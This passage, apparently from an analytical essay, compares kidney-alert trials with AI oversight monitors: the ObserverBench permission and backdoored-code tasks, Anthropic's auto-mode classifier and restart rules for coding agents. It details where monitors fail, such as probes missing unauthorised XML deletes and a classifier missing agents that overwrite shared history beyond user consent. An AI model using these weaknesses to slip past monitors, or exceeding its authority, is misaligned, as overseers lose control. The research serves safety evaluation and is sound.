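The table shows statistically clear changes in care but no statistically clear differences in outcome. The Nanjing result is perhaps the most instructive. Doctors there ordered nearly three times as many urine tests and halved the share of patients who received certain painkillers in the next three days, but kidney function, the trial's main outcome, was no better.

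The trial of drug alerts came closest to succeeding. Among patients on proton pump inhibitors, 27% had a bad outcome with the alert and 31% without it, but the alert raised the share who stopped taking the drug only from 17% to 22%. Stopping the drug in five more patients per hundred is very unlikely to have prevented four bad outcomes, and the researchers estimate that it explains about a tenth of the effect. Like the deaths in the earlier trial, this is a subgroup result without a convincing mechanism, and it deserves the same caution.

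*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts (relative risk 0.91), particularly where the alert came with a set of recommended measures (0.85), but dialysis was more frequent (1.16). The increase in dialysis could mean harm or that doctors treated patients who needed it, and Chen and colleagues rate the evidence on dialysis as very uncertain.

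Only six of the pooled studies were randomised. This matters because Li and colleagues found that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes, while the randomised trials had less favourable results. A hospital that compares its results before and after installing an alert will also credit the alert with any other improvements made in the meantime.

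More advanced prediction has not solved the problem so far. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning score to find patients before kidney injury showed in their blood, then randomised 180 of them in Chicago to an early visit from a kidney specialist or to usual care. The score did find patients at risk, as 16.1% went on to develop moderate or severe injury, slightly more than the 12.0% the researchers had expected from earlier data. The visits made no detectable difference to kidney function, although a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The patients' own doctors fully carried out fewer than half of the specialists' recommendations.

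Churpek and colleagues contrast this with the BigpAK-2 trial, in which a urine test identified 1,180 surgical patients at risk of kidney injury. In the intervention group, 47% of patients received the full set of recommended measures, compared with 5% under usual care, and 14.4% developed moderate or severe injury, compared with 22.3%. Every patient had already tested positive, so the trial measured the value of the response rather than of the test. The result suggests that a warning of kidney injury can be useful if it reliably leads to effective treatment that patients would not otherwise get.

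### The response that labels leave out

Wilson says in his slides that an alert cannot work if the doctor already knows about the problem, does not care about it, has no specific action to take, or takes one that makes no difference to the patient. He thinks kidney alerts fail mainly for the last two reasons.

These conditions translate into terms that the net benefit formula lacks. Let $d_B$ be the increase, caused by the alarm, in the share of flagged bad cases on which the user acts, and $d_G$ the same increase for flagged good cases. Let $e$ be the share of the harm that the action prevents. If $w$ is the cost of acting on a good case, as a fraction of one fully prevented harm, the realised gain per case is

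$$d_B\,e\,\frac{TP}{N}-d_G\,w\,\frac{FP}{N}.$$

Calculating net benefit from labelled cases assumes that $d_B$, $d_G$ and $e$ all equal 1. Labels contain no information about these values, and only an experiment that withholds some alarms can measure them. Aklilu and colleagues did this particularly well. Their experts wrote recommendations for every patient, so the researchers could see that doctors did what 24.3% of the withheld recommendations advised. Delivering the note changed whether doctors acted on fewer than 10 recommendations in 100. In Nanjing the changes in behaviour were about twice as large, and $e$ was apparently close to zero. If the alert did cause the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, $e$ was negative there.

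Surveying users cannot replace a randomised trial. In a survey reported in Wilson's slides, 147 of 188 respondents found the kidney team's recommendations helpful, although the patients did no better.

An analyst can also use trial data to choose which alerts to send. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reanalyses the first randomised trial of kidney alerts, which included 2,393 patients at the University of Pennsylvania and showed no overall benefit. The reanalysis used uplift modelling, which predicts how much an alert would change a patient's outcome rather than how likely the patient is to be ill. The model predicted the most benefit for older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine. An alert's effect on the patient is the right quantity to predict when deciding whether to send it, but these predictions still need to be tested in a trial of their own.

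A company could test an AI monitor in the same way, by logging alarms silently for a random half of its agents' runs and comparing the damage in the two halves. But if damage is rare, the test needs a very large number of runs. The kidney trial could work with 6,030 patients because about a fifth of them had a bad outcome. If one run in a thousand does damage and the monitor prevents a fifth of those cases, the company would need about 470,000 runs in each half to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula. A company with fewer runs would have to plant bad ones among the real ones, and its reviewers might not treat planted cases like real ones.

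## A permission check in which the perfect classifier was not the best monitor

A randomised trial can show whether a monitor is worth having, but it is slow. A faster test fixes in advance how the overseer responds to a monitor's scores, assigns a loss to each outcome and adds up the losses for each monitor. ObserverBench, a benchmark that Erramilli released as a single-author preprint in September 2026, uses this method and reports a monitor's accuracy separately from the loss from acting on its scores.

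One of its tasks is a permission check. In a typical case, someone asks a workspace assistant to delete a file in workspace A when the user has granted access only to workspace B. A monitor scores each request. A fixed rule then blocks the 10% of requests with the highest scores, escalates the next 10% and allows the rest. Loss comes mainly from unauthorised requests that the rule allows, and an unauthorised delete adds more loss than an unauthorised read. Needless interventions add a small loss. The assistant never carries out the requests, so the harm is hypothetical.

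The requests come in pairs that ask for the same operation on the same resource, but one prompt grants access to that resource and the other grants access elsewhere. A monitor can't tell them apart by learning that deletes are dangerous, so it has to use the permission. This precaution is useful because many monitors don't use the rule they are supposed to apply. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested detectors that check text against written regulations and found that deleting or swapping the regulation left their accuracy unchanged. One detector cited the position of the right clause more than 90% of the time but barely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced the clause with a permissive one.

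### Six monitors and their losses

Erramilli held out 384 pairs, or 768 requests, for the final test. They fall into four equal groups. The first uses operations and prompt formats that appear in the training data. The second consists of deletes, the third uses an XML format, and the fourth consists of deletes in that format. Neither deletes nor the XML format appear in the training data.

The requests go to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The activation probes use its activations at the last position of the prompt, along with the requested action and its severity. Erramilli trained one probe to predict the label (authorised or not) and another to predict the cost of a violation directly. A third monitor multiplies the label probe's score by the severity of the action. An "action-only" monitor uses the requested action but not the permission. Two others use the prompt text and the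 model's own output scores. For reference, an oracle ranks the requests by their true labels and costs.

| Monitor | Mean loss | Tail loss (worst cases) | Share of harm missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (allow everything) | 5.010 | 19.026 | 100% |
| Label probe | 3.334 | 18.182 | 66.5% |
| Action-only | 3.176 | 13.987 | 62.3% |
| Cost probe | 2.520 | 16.545 | 50.2% |
| Label probe × severity | 2.155 | 14.026 | 42.9% |
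| Prompt text × severity | 2.032 | 12.857 | 40.5% |
| Model's output scores × severity | 1.744 | 10.078 | 34.7% |
| Oracle | 1.740 | 10.039 | 34.6% |

The label probe had an AUROC of 1.000, so every unauthorised request scored above every authorised one. It still had the highest mean loss of the six monitors. Multiplying its score by severity lowered the AUROC to 0.954 and reduced the loss by 35%.

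The action-only monitor also had a lower loss than the perfect classifier, although about half of its interventions fell on authorised requests. Its AUROC has to be 0.5, because the two requests in a pair are for the same action and so get the same score. Its advantage over the perfect classifier depends on the task's small penalty for needless interventions. The harm that the action-only monitor missed accounts for about 3.12 of its loss of 3.18, and interference with authorised requests accounts for only about 0.05. If the penalty were roughly four times as high, the perfect classifier would have the lower loss.

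The severity-weighted probe improved the average but not the worst cases. Its tail loss was almost the same as the action-only monitor's.

### Why severity reversed the ranking

Of the 768 requests, 384 are unauthorised, and the rule can act on only about 150. A perfect classifier ensures that all of these interventions go to unauthorised requests. AUROC does not measure which of the 384 receive them, because it only compares unauthorised requests with authorised ones. Even the oracle can't prevent all of the serious harm, because it has to let through about 40 of the 192 unauthorised deletes.

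In this invented example, five of ten requests are unauthorised. The rule blocks one request and escalates another, and either action prevents the harm. An unauthorised delete does 10 units of harm and an unauthorised read does 1.

| Request | Score | Harm if unauthorised | Score × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised read 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Unauthorised read 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Unauthorised read 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
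| Unauthorised delete 1 | 0.85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Unauthorised delete 2 | 0.80 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Authorised delete 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Authorised delete 2 | 0.08 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Three authorised reads | 0.05 or less | 1 | 0.05 or less |

The plain score separates the two kinds of request perfectly, but the rule uses both interventions on reads, so one read and two deletes get through and do 21 units of harm. The weighted score stops both deletes, and the three reads that get through do 3 units of harm. Its AUROC is only 0.88 because the first authorised delete now ranks above all three unauthorised reads, which puts 3 of the 25 possible pairs in the wrong order. Those mistakes don't change which requests are stopped, since all four requests are below the cut-off. The same probably happened in ObserverBench, where the weighted probe lost no utility on authorised requests.

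A perfect classifier can do worse than another monitor here only when there are more bad cases than interventions. If only 5% of the 768 requests were unauthorised, the rule would block all 38 of them under a perfect classifier, and weighting by severity could only do harm, by moving an authorised delete ahead of an unauthorised read. Half of ObserverBench's test set is unsafe, so severity matters much more there than it would in most deployments with the same budget. Severity would also matter to a company with 100 bad runs among 100,000 and time to open only 20, provided its monitor ranked mostly bad runs at the top.

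A full ROC curve would not have shown the problem either, because it distinguishes only two classes and the permission check has at least three states: an authorised action, an unauthorised read and an unauthorised delete.

Multiplying by severity is the standard solution when capacity is limited. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, consider a bank whose investigators can examine only a few suspicious card transactions each day. Let $w_i$ be the chance that the bank has the capacity to fill the $i$-th slot in the queue, so that $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and let $r_j$ be the expected payoff from investigating transaction $j$. Suppose $i$ is ahead of $j$ in the queue and has the higher payoff. Swapping them would lose

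$$(w_i r_i+w_j r_j)-(w_i r_j+w_j r_i)=(w_i-w_j)(r_i-r_j)\ge 0.$$

No swap can help, so the bank should sort by expected payoff. The same argument applies to the permission check if $w_i$ is the share of harm that an intervention prevents and $r_j$ is the probability that a request is unauthorised times the harm it would do. Vanderschueren and colleagues also object to training an ordinary classifier for such a queue, because training puts as much effort into cases that nobody will examine as into those that someone will. Models they trained to rank the top of the queue well had higher expected profit on various business data sets.

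*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a fuller score for choosing which AI answers to review,

$$\frac{r\,c\,h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how much an intervention could do about it, $h$ is the severity and $q$ is the cost of the review. For this score to represent expected benefit, $r$ has to be calibrated, $c$ and $h$ have to be real quantities rather than ranks, and losses have to add up. Calibration matters more here than it does for a plain ranking. Squaring every score in the example would leave the AUROC of the plain score at 1, but it would change the order of the weighted scores.

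*CASEL* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a simulation of agents that use tools. Directing scrutiny by severity-weighted risk and by whether an action could be undone, rather than by uncertainty, roughly halved severe side effects. The results depend on assumptions about how well each intervention works and how much burden it imposes, so they are better evidence for the arithmetic than for what would happen in practice.

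In another ObserverBench experiment, which had no limit on the number of interventions, a good estimate again did not guarantee a good decision. The aim was to switch off a set of attention heads (the components that move information between words) so that GPT-2-small's preference for the correct name in a sentence fell by a target amount. One predictor estimated each set's average effect, and the other estimated how far each set would typically miss the target. A set that lowers the preference by 1 on every prompt has the same average effect as a set that alternates between 0 and 2, but only the consistent set always hits a target of 1. With that target, the second predictor's choices had 18.5% lower loss than the first's. With a target of 0.5, they were still better than the first's but 46% worse than switching off nothing. Doing nothing was also the harder baseline to beat for the robot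 monitors in *RESCUE*.

### When the model's own answer is enough

Erramilli's best monitor in the permission check multiplied severity by the difference between the model's output scores for "block" and "allow". It used no probe, and its loss of 1.744 was almost the same as the oracle's 1.740, so the probe adds nothing where those output scores are available.

Erramilli designed this comparison and the one with the prompt text after seeing the first results on the test set, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons fixed beforehand. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the prompt asks the model directly whether to allow the request and the model answered correctly every time, so a monitor that reads the answer should do well.

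Other researchers have found that outputs can predict nearly as well as probes in harder settings. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two answers, inserted a hint or a malicious instruction, and tested whether monitors could predict if the insertion had changed the answer. Across four models, the gap between the scores for the two answers predicted this with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for trained monitors with access to the model's original internal computations. The trained monitors had a larger advantage on cases where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, so internal access can be worth having in some cases even when the average difference is small.

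In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for the confidence of a model's output removed an average of 57.7% of the apparent signal in activation probes across 13 models, leaving information that confidence alone does not provide.

Probes can also lose their advantage on new data. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a probe for errors in mathematical reasoning lost 0.04 to 0.27 AUROC in all six transfers between two sets of problems. The judging model's own probability of answering "yes" needed no training and beat the transferred probe in five of the six transfers. Each transfer also changed the numerical precision and the length limit on replies, so the new problems may not fully explain the losses.

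### Scores that shift between groups

The label probe separated authorised and unauthorised requests perfectly within each of the four groups, but the scale of its scores differed between groups. A single cut-off for all four therefore gave 63.2% of the interventions (about 96) to deletes in familiar formats, enough to cover every unauthorised delete in that group. Deletes in the new XML format received only 18.4%, although that group has just as many unauthorised requests and they are just as serious.

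Among the XML deletes, the probe caught only 29.2% of the unauthorised requests, while the monitor that used the model's output scores caught 69.8%. The probe's loss on these deletes was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for the action-only monitor. Weighting by severity can't correct this, because a prompt's format doesn't affect how much harm a delete does.

Applying the common cut-off and comparing the share of bad cases caught in each group is a better way to detect the shift. An AUROC for each group would not have revealed it, since all four were perfect. Setting the scale separately for each operation and format might solve the problem, but ObserverBench can't test this because its calibration data contain no deletes and no XML.

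Sadhu and colleagues found a more extreme version in regulatory monitoring. When they used one threshold for all domains, the false-positive rate at 95% recall rose to between 77% and 94%. They also tested existing safety classifiers on regulatory cases. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but it was of little use at its original threshold, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.804.

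### Backdoors in code

ObserverBench's second safety task uses programming problems from the APPS collection. Each of the 1,444 problems has an honest solution and one with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker could exploit. The data set's creators had verified that the backdoors work. A monitor scores each solution, and an auditor opens the ones with the highest scores. Every backdoored solution that the auditor does not open counts as one escape, regardless of severity.

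The test set has 744 pairs of solutions, and half of the solutions have backdoors. At this base rate, an auditor who opens the 2% of solutions that a monitor ranks as most suspicious, or 29, will find mostly backdoors even if the monitor is weak. On Qwen2.5-7B, all 29 solutions chosen by a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 had backdoors, as did 27 of the 29 chosen by a simple prompted monitor with an AUROC of 0.786. Erramilli therefore also resampled the scores into 2,000 populations in which only 1% of solutions, about 15 in each, had a backdoor. With the same 2% budget, the probe missed an average of 2.65 backdoors per population, and the prompted monitor missed 11.85.

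In those populations, AUROC sometimes ranked the monitor that improved decisions less above the one that improved them more. The next table shows two pairs of monitors, one on Google's Gemma-2-9B and one on Qwen3.5-9B. The SAE probe uses activations that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has converted into a larger set of features. The text monitor uses the words and characters of the problem and the code.

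| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Backdoors that escaped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Detailed prompt | 0.893 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAE probe | 0.870 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Basic prompt | 0.876 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Text monitor | 0.868 | 9.1 |

These reversals have a different cause from the one in the permission check. The ranking depends on which part of the ROC curve is used, as it did with Monitors A and B, and a 2% budget uses only the far left. Reporting recall at a low false-positive rate would reveal this, but it would not have helped with the permission check, because recall counts an unauthorised read and an unauthorised delete equally.

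The Gemma result is the weaker of the two. The difference averaged 1.73 escapes, but in individual populations it ranged from 2 in favour of the prompted monitor to 6 in favour of the SAE probe.

No single monitor was best on every model. Erramilli collected one set of activations while the model read only the problem and the code, and another when the prompt also included an instruction to give a verdict. The first set produced the better probe on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2.65 escapes against 3.94. The second was better on Gemma, with 2.18 against 4.95, and on Qwen3.5-9B, with 1.98 against 6.60. The detailed prompt's AUROC fell from 0.893 on Gemma to 0.645 on Qwen3.5-9B. A company that changes models therefore has to test its monitor again, even if the new model is from the same family.

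Probes clearly beat the model's output scores on Qwen2.5-7B, where a monitor trained on those scores missed 9.15 backdoors. So output scores were enough for the permission check but not for this task. All the backdoors came from a stored collection, and none adapted to the monitor.

### Permission checks in real use

Erramilli chose the harm values in ObserverBench. The argument for ranking monitors by expected harm does not depend on these values, but the size of every gap in the loss table does. If reads and deletes were equally harmful, the perfect classifier would also be the best monitor. Reading a password file without authorisation can easily be worse than deleting a draft, so even the order of severity needs some thought.

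Real permissions are also less clear than the benchmark's exact rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may take an action. On 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, it had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 needless blocks. ObserverBench's rule would have blocked 1,000 of those actions and escalated another 1,000. The classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

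In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the agent might overwrite the shared history. No exact rule determines whether the instruction covers that. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds executable tasks from real cases of this kind and judges separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it exceeded its authority. Researchers could use these tasks to measure how much work is lost when a monitor needlessly blocks an action, instead of assuming a figure.

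Anthropic's system takes severity into account before the classifier runs. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and changes outside the project. A blocked agent normally gets the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

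## Restarting coding agents: why 90% accuracy can help or hurt

A false alarm wastes much more than one retry when the overseer responds by discarding the whole attempt. Suppose a coding agent has used half its budget on a software bug when a monitor predicts that it will fail. The overseer can let the agent continue, or erase its work and start again with the remaining budget. Even if the monitor is right, restarting may not help because the new attempt can also fail, whereas a block in the permission check was certain to stop the unauthorised action.

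### The gain from restarting on an alarm

Jain and Vedam derive a formula for how such restarts change the success rate among attempts at a single task that are still unfinished when the monitor classifies them. Let $q$ be the probability that an attempt succeeds if it continues, and $p$ the probability that a restart succeeds with the remaining budget. The monitor's recall on failures is $\tau$, and its false-positive rate on would-be successes is $\phi$.

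Only flagged attempts change. A share $(1-q)\tau$ of all attempts would have failed and get an alarm. Restarting raises their chance of success from zero to $p$, which adds $(1-q)\tau p$. Another share $q\phi$ would have succeeded and get a false alarm. Restarting lowers their chance from one to $p$, which costs $q\phi(1-p)$. The total change in the success rate is

$$G=(1-q)\tau p-q\phi(1-p).$$

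Jain and Vedam's example has $q=0.5$, $\tau=0.9$ and $\phi=0.1$. Of 1,000 attempts, the monitor flags 450 of the 500 that would fail and 50 of the 500 that would succeed, so its accuracy is 90%. The overseer restarts every flagged attempt. If restarts never work, the overseer loses 50 successes, or 5 percentage points. If 80% of restarts work, the overseer gains 360 successes and loses 10, a net gain of 35 percentage points. The example is analytical and does not use data from a real monitor.

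The next table compares this monitor with two other policies. All figures are changes in percentage points relative to letting every attempt continue.

| Restart success $p$ | Restart on alarms | Restart every attempt | Restart on a perfect monitor's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −40 | +5 |
| 0.5 | +20 | 0 | +25 |
| 0.8 | +35 | +30 | +40 |
| 1 | +45 | +50 | +50 |

The monitor accounts for only 5 of the 35 points gained at $p=0.8$, because restarting every attempt without consulting it would gain 30. The monitor contributes most when restarting and continuing are equally good on average. When $p$ exceeds 0.9, the overseer would do better to ignore it and restart every attempt.

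The last column shows the maximum gain, $(1-q)p$, which a monitor reaches if it flags every failure and no success. When $p$ is zero, even a perfect monitor adds no successes, although stopping early can still save money.

Rearranging the formula shows when restarting on an alarm is better than continuing:

$$p>\frac{q\phi}{(1-q)\tau+q\phi}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of flagged attempts that would have succeeded anyway, or one minus the precision, which is 10% in the example. If the agent normally succeeds 90% of the time, the monitor's accuracy is still 90%, but half its alarms are false, so a restart must succeed more than half the time to help. The overseer can use precision to work out how often a restart must succeed, but can't learn from any classification measure how often it actually will.

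### Which errors matter, and what a summary can leave out

The difference between continuing and restarting also changes during an attempt. Write $\Delta(h)$ for the chance of success from continuing after history $h$, minus the chance from restarting. An overseer who picks the worse action loses $|\Delta(h)|$, and one who picks the better action loses nothing. A decision rule $d$ therefore falls short of the best rule $d^*$ by

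$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta(h)|\;\mathbf{1}\{d(h)\neq d^*(h)\}\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two rules disagree and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two actions' chances of success differ by 1 percentage point in 90 of 100 decisions and by 50 points in the other 10. A rule that is right only in the 90 close cases is 90% accurate and loses an average of 5 successes per 100 decisions. A rule that is right only in the other 10 is 10% accurate but loses an average of 0.9. Errors here differ in how much they reduce the chance of success, while errors in the permission check differed in the severity of the harm. The effect on success is harder to measure than the severity of harm because a finished attempt shows the result of only one of the two actions.

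Long attempts produce long records, so a monitor may have to work from a summary. If $D=-\Delta$ is the advantage of restarting and $S$ is the summary, Jain and Vedam show that using the summary instead of the full record costs

$$\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}|D|-\mathbb{E}\big|\mathbb{E}[D\mid S]\big|\Big).$$

Using the summary instead of the full history makes decisions no worse if the summary never groups together histories that call for different actions. This is the condition for passing their version of Blackwell's test.

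In the following invented example, the four kinds of history are equally common.

| | No edits saved | Edits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a command | Restarting is better by 40 points | Continuing is better by 10 points |
| Agent does not repeat | Restarting is better by 20 points | Continuing is better by 50 points |

An overseer with the full record restarts the agents that have made no edits and gains 15 points on average over always continuing. A summary that records only whether each agent has made edits gives the same gain. With a summary that records only repetition, the overseer restarts every agent that repeats a command and gains 7.5 points. In this example, recording edits is more useful than recording repetition, even though repetition may look more like failure.

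### A fixed restart rule on two models

Jain and Vedam tested a simple rule, not a trained monitor. The rule restarts any attempt that has not solved its task after a fixed number of calls to the model. Elapsed time is a weak guide because an attempt that is about to finish can look the same as one that is permanently stuck. Suppose continuing is certain to work in the first case, and a restart works with probability $p$ in the second. In one of the two cases, a rule that can't tell them apart must then have a success probability at least $p/(1+p)$ below that of the best choice, which is 44 percentage points at $p=0.8$.

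The experiments used 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issues belong to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. Jain and Vedam collected 194 runs across all stages. They ran the hidden tests after every action, so they knew at which call each attempt first solved its issue. This let them calculate from the recorded attempts how a restart rule would have performed.

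They began with seven issues and made five attempts at each with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each attempt had 30 calls. On these issues, a cut-off of 16 calls was among the best for Luna, so they applied it to DeepSeek and then to new issues.

| Model and issues | No restart | Restart after call 16 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first 7 issues | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 (0.00 to 6.86) |
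| DeepSeek, same 7 issues | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 (−69.14 to −17.71) |
| Luna, 7 new issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, 5 harder issues | 4% | 0% | −4.00 (−16.00 to 0.00) |
| Luna, all 19 issues | 68.42% | 68.21% | −0.21 (−4.21 to 2.53) |

Luna usually solved an issue in fewer than ten calls, while DeepSeek needed about 20 or more for most issues. Restarting DeepSeek after call 16 threw away attempts that were close to finishing and left too few calls for new ones.

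Luna's gain came from a single attempt. On five of the seven issues, every Luna attempt had succeeded by call 16. On the sixth, four of the five attempts succeeded in fewer than 14 calls, while the other was still unfinished at call 16 and later failed. No attempt solved the seventh issue. The gain is therefore $\frac17\times\frac15\times\frac45$, or 2.29 points. When Jain and Vedam chose the cut-off on six issues and tested it on the one left out, the gain became a loss of 7.31 points.

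A perfect failure monitor at call 16 would not have helped DeepSeek either. All of its failures were on issues that none of its attempts had solved within 14 calls, so the estimated chance of a restart succeeding was zero. The same was true of Luna's 24 failures on the harder issues. A test set can therefore contain many failures and still leave a monitor almost no room to improve the outcome. But these estimates come from only five attempts per issue, so they don't rule out that a restart could work.

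In a later experiment, Jain and Vedam gave Luna 60 calls on four of the hardest issues. Most attempts ended early because the agent gave three invalid responses in a row. Clearing the conversation at that point, while keeping the agent's files, reduced the share of attempts that ended this way from 90% to zero. A team that tracked only this error would have recorded a great improvement, but the agent solved none of 20 attempts with the reset, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%.

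### An audit that can abstain

Jain and Vedam also propose an audit that uses existing attempts to decide whether restarting is better than continuing on a given task at a given time. It estimates $q$ from the attempts that are still unfinished at that time, and $p$ from the fraction of all attempts at the task that succeed within the number of calls that would remain. It then calculates a binomial interval for each. The audit returns "restart" if the whole interval for restarting lies above the one for continuing, "continue" if it lies entirely below, and "abstain" if the two overlap.

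An audit that makes many comparisons will get some wrong by chance, so Jain and Vedam divide a 5% allowance for error equally among all the intervals. This keeps the chance of even one wrong "restart" or "continue" to at most 5%, provided that attempts at the same task are independent and future conditions match the recorded ones.

The audit covered 130 of the paper's runs, with five attempts at each of 26 combinations of issue and model. Six decision times per combination gave 156 comparisons. In 53 of them no attempt was still running, and the audit abstained on the other 103.

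Five attempts per cell could not have produced any other result. If none of five attempts succeeds, the upper end of the interval is

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{4\times156}\right)^{1/5}\approx0.85.$$

If all five attempts succeed, the lower end of the interval is about 0.15. Even if every continued attempt failed and every fresh one succeeded, the two intervals would overlap. Separating them would take at least 14 attempts on each side, or seven with no allowance for the other 155 comparisons. The 103 abstentions therefore reflect the sample size and are not evidence about whether restarts help.

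The rule makes sense for a company that runs the same task many times, but few companies will send an agent to fix the same bug 14 times. Combining similar tasks would reduce the number of attempts, but it requires assumptions that someone has to check on new data. An abstention also does not mean that continuing is better.

The evidence from these experiments is narrow. All the issues come from one repository, and the two models share only seven of them. Jain and Vedam designed the audit after seeing the results. The experiments show that a fixed cut-off may not carry over to another model, but they included no trained monitor, so it is still unknown how well a monitor that reads the agent's work would do.

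### Learned restart systems

Jain and Vedam cite two trained or experience-based systems as positive evidence. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model trained to predict failure from the issue and the agent's last eight steps. After an alarm, the agent starts again from the original code but can inspect, apply or discard the edits from the stopped attempt. The paper compares this with a cold restart, which discards the edits.

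Their test with Qwen3.6-27B had 500 runs on 100 issues. Without a monitor, the agent resolved the issue in 66.6% of runs. The monitor's threshold was meant to flag a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. It flagged 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| Response to the same alarms | Failures rescued (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Issues resolved | Extra tokens used |
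|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with earlier edits | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

The same alarms gained 0.2 points with cold restarts and 5.2 with restarts that included the earlier edits. This fits the threshold for $p$, because 41% of the flagged runs would have succeeded without a restart, and restarting had to beat that rate to help. Cold restarts succeeded in 42% of flagged runs, and restarts with the earlier edits in 55%.

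An overseer who used the agent's overall success rate of 66.6% for $p$ would have predicted a gain of nearly 10 points from cold restarts. That prediction would have been wrong because the flagged runs included many hard issues. The formula assumes that a restart is equally likely to succeed whether the original attempt would have succeeded or failed, which is plausible for a single task but not for a mix of easy and hard ones. Cold restarts succeeded in 20% of the flagged runs that would have failed and in about 73% of those that would have succeeded.

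The comparison with Jain and Vedam's setting is also not quite fair, because each restart got a fresh budget instead of what was left of the original one. Part of the 5.2-point gain comes from using 43.8% more tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for).

The monitor is more useful for saving money. At a stricter threshold, stopping flagged runs without restarting them saved 20.4% of tokens and lost 16 of 333 successes (4.8%), so the cost per resolved issue fell by about 16%. *StopLoss* (2026) explains that stopping runs is worthwhile only when the computation avoided outweighs the monitoring cost and the successes lost. Its trained monitor cost $0.15 to run on 213 attempts, while the language-model judges cost between $2.03 and $15.36. Training raised the average AUROC of one of its models only from 0.491 to 0.606, but at such a low cost, even a weak signal can save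 more money than it takes to run the monitor.

The other system, *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), also stops early but never restarts. It gives coding agents a summary of a similar issue that an agent has already solved. The agent stops once it is confident that its fix is good enough, and some agents also stop producing alternative fixes when an issue looks hopeless. Costs fell by 19% to 55% across three agents with two models each, and the share of issues resolved never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Much of this saving may come from ending work that has already succeeded, so the result is weak evidence for restarting after a predicted failure.

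### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A monitor can predict failure well by recognising hard tasks, but this helps little in deciding whether to restart. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success on any attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A monitor that flags every attempt at a hard task and no others has a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 10% and an accuracy of 90%. With $q$ and the average $p$ both at 0.5, the formula gives a gain of 20 percentage points. The true gain is zero, because restarting a hard task leaves its chance of success at 10%.

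Srinivasan, Li and colleagues looked for this problem in *Continue or Restart?* (2026), using 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents, many of them at the same issue. They calculated AUROC first across all attempts and then within issues, where they compared successes only with failures on the same issue. A predictor based only on how often other attempts had solved the issue scored 0.97 across all attempts but 0.50 within issues, no better than guessing.

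Monitors that read the first 20,000 tokens of an attempt also scored about 0.50 within issues, including a version of Wang and colleagues' monitor (interval 0.48 to 0.51). On the largest data set, a simpler model reached 0.54 after 40,000 tokens, but by then 31% of attempts had finished and a restart would have had less budget left.

Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated cold restarts at 20,000 tokens, with both attempts sharing one token limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the lowest-scoring attempts beat restarting the same number at random by up to 1.98 points. Of that gain, 1.75 points came from which issues the monitor chose, because it concentrated restarts on hard issues, where there were fewer successes to lose. Continuing was still much better, resolving 28.7% of attempts compared with 20.7% for restarting. Continuing was better in 216 of 224 combinations of agent,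 limit, threshold and restart policy, and tied in seven. In the remaining one, restarting resolved less than 0.01 points more and used more tokens. Random restarts are therefore too easy a baseline, as random alarms were for the robot monitors in *RESCUE*.

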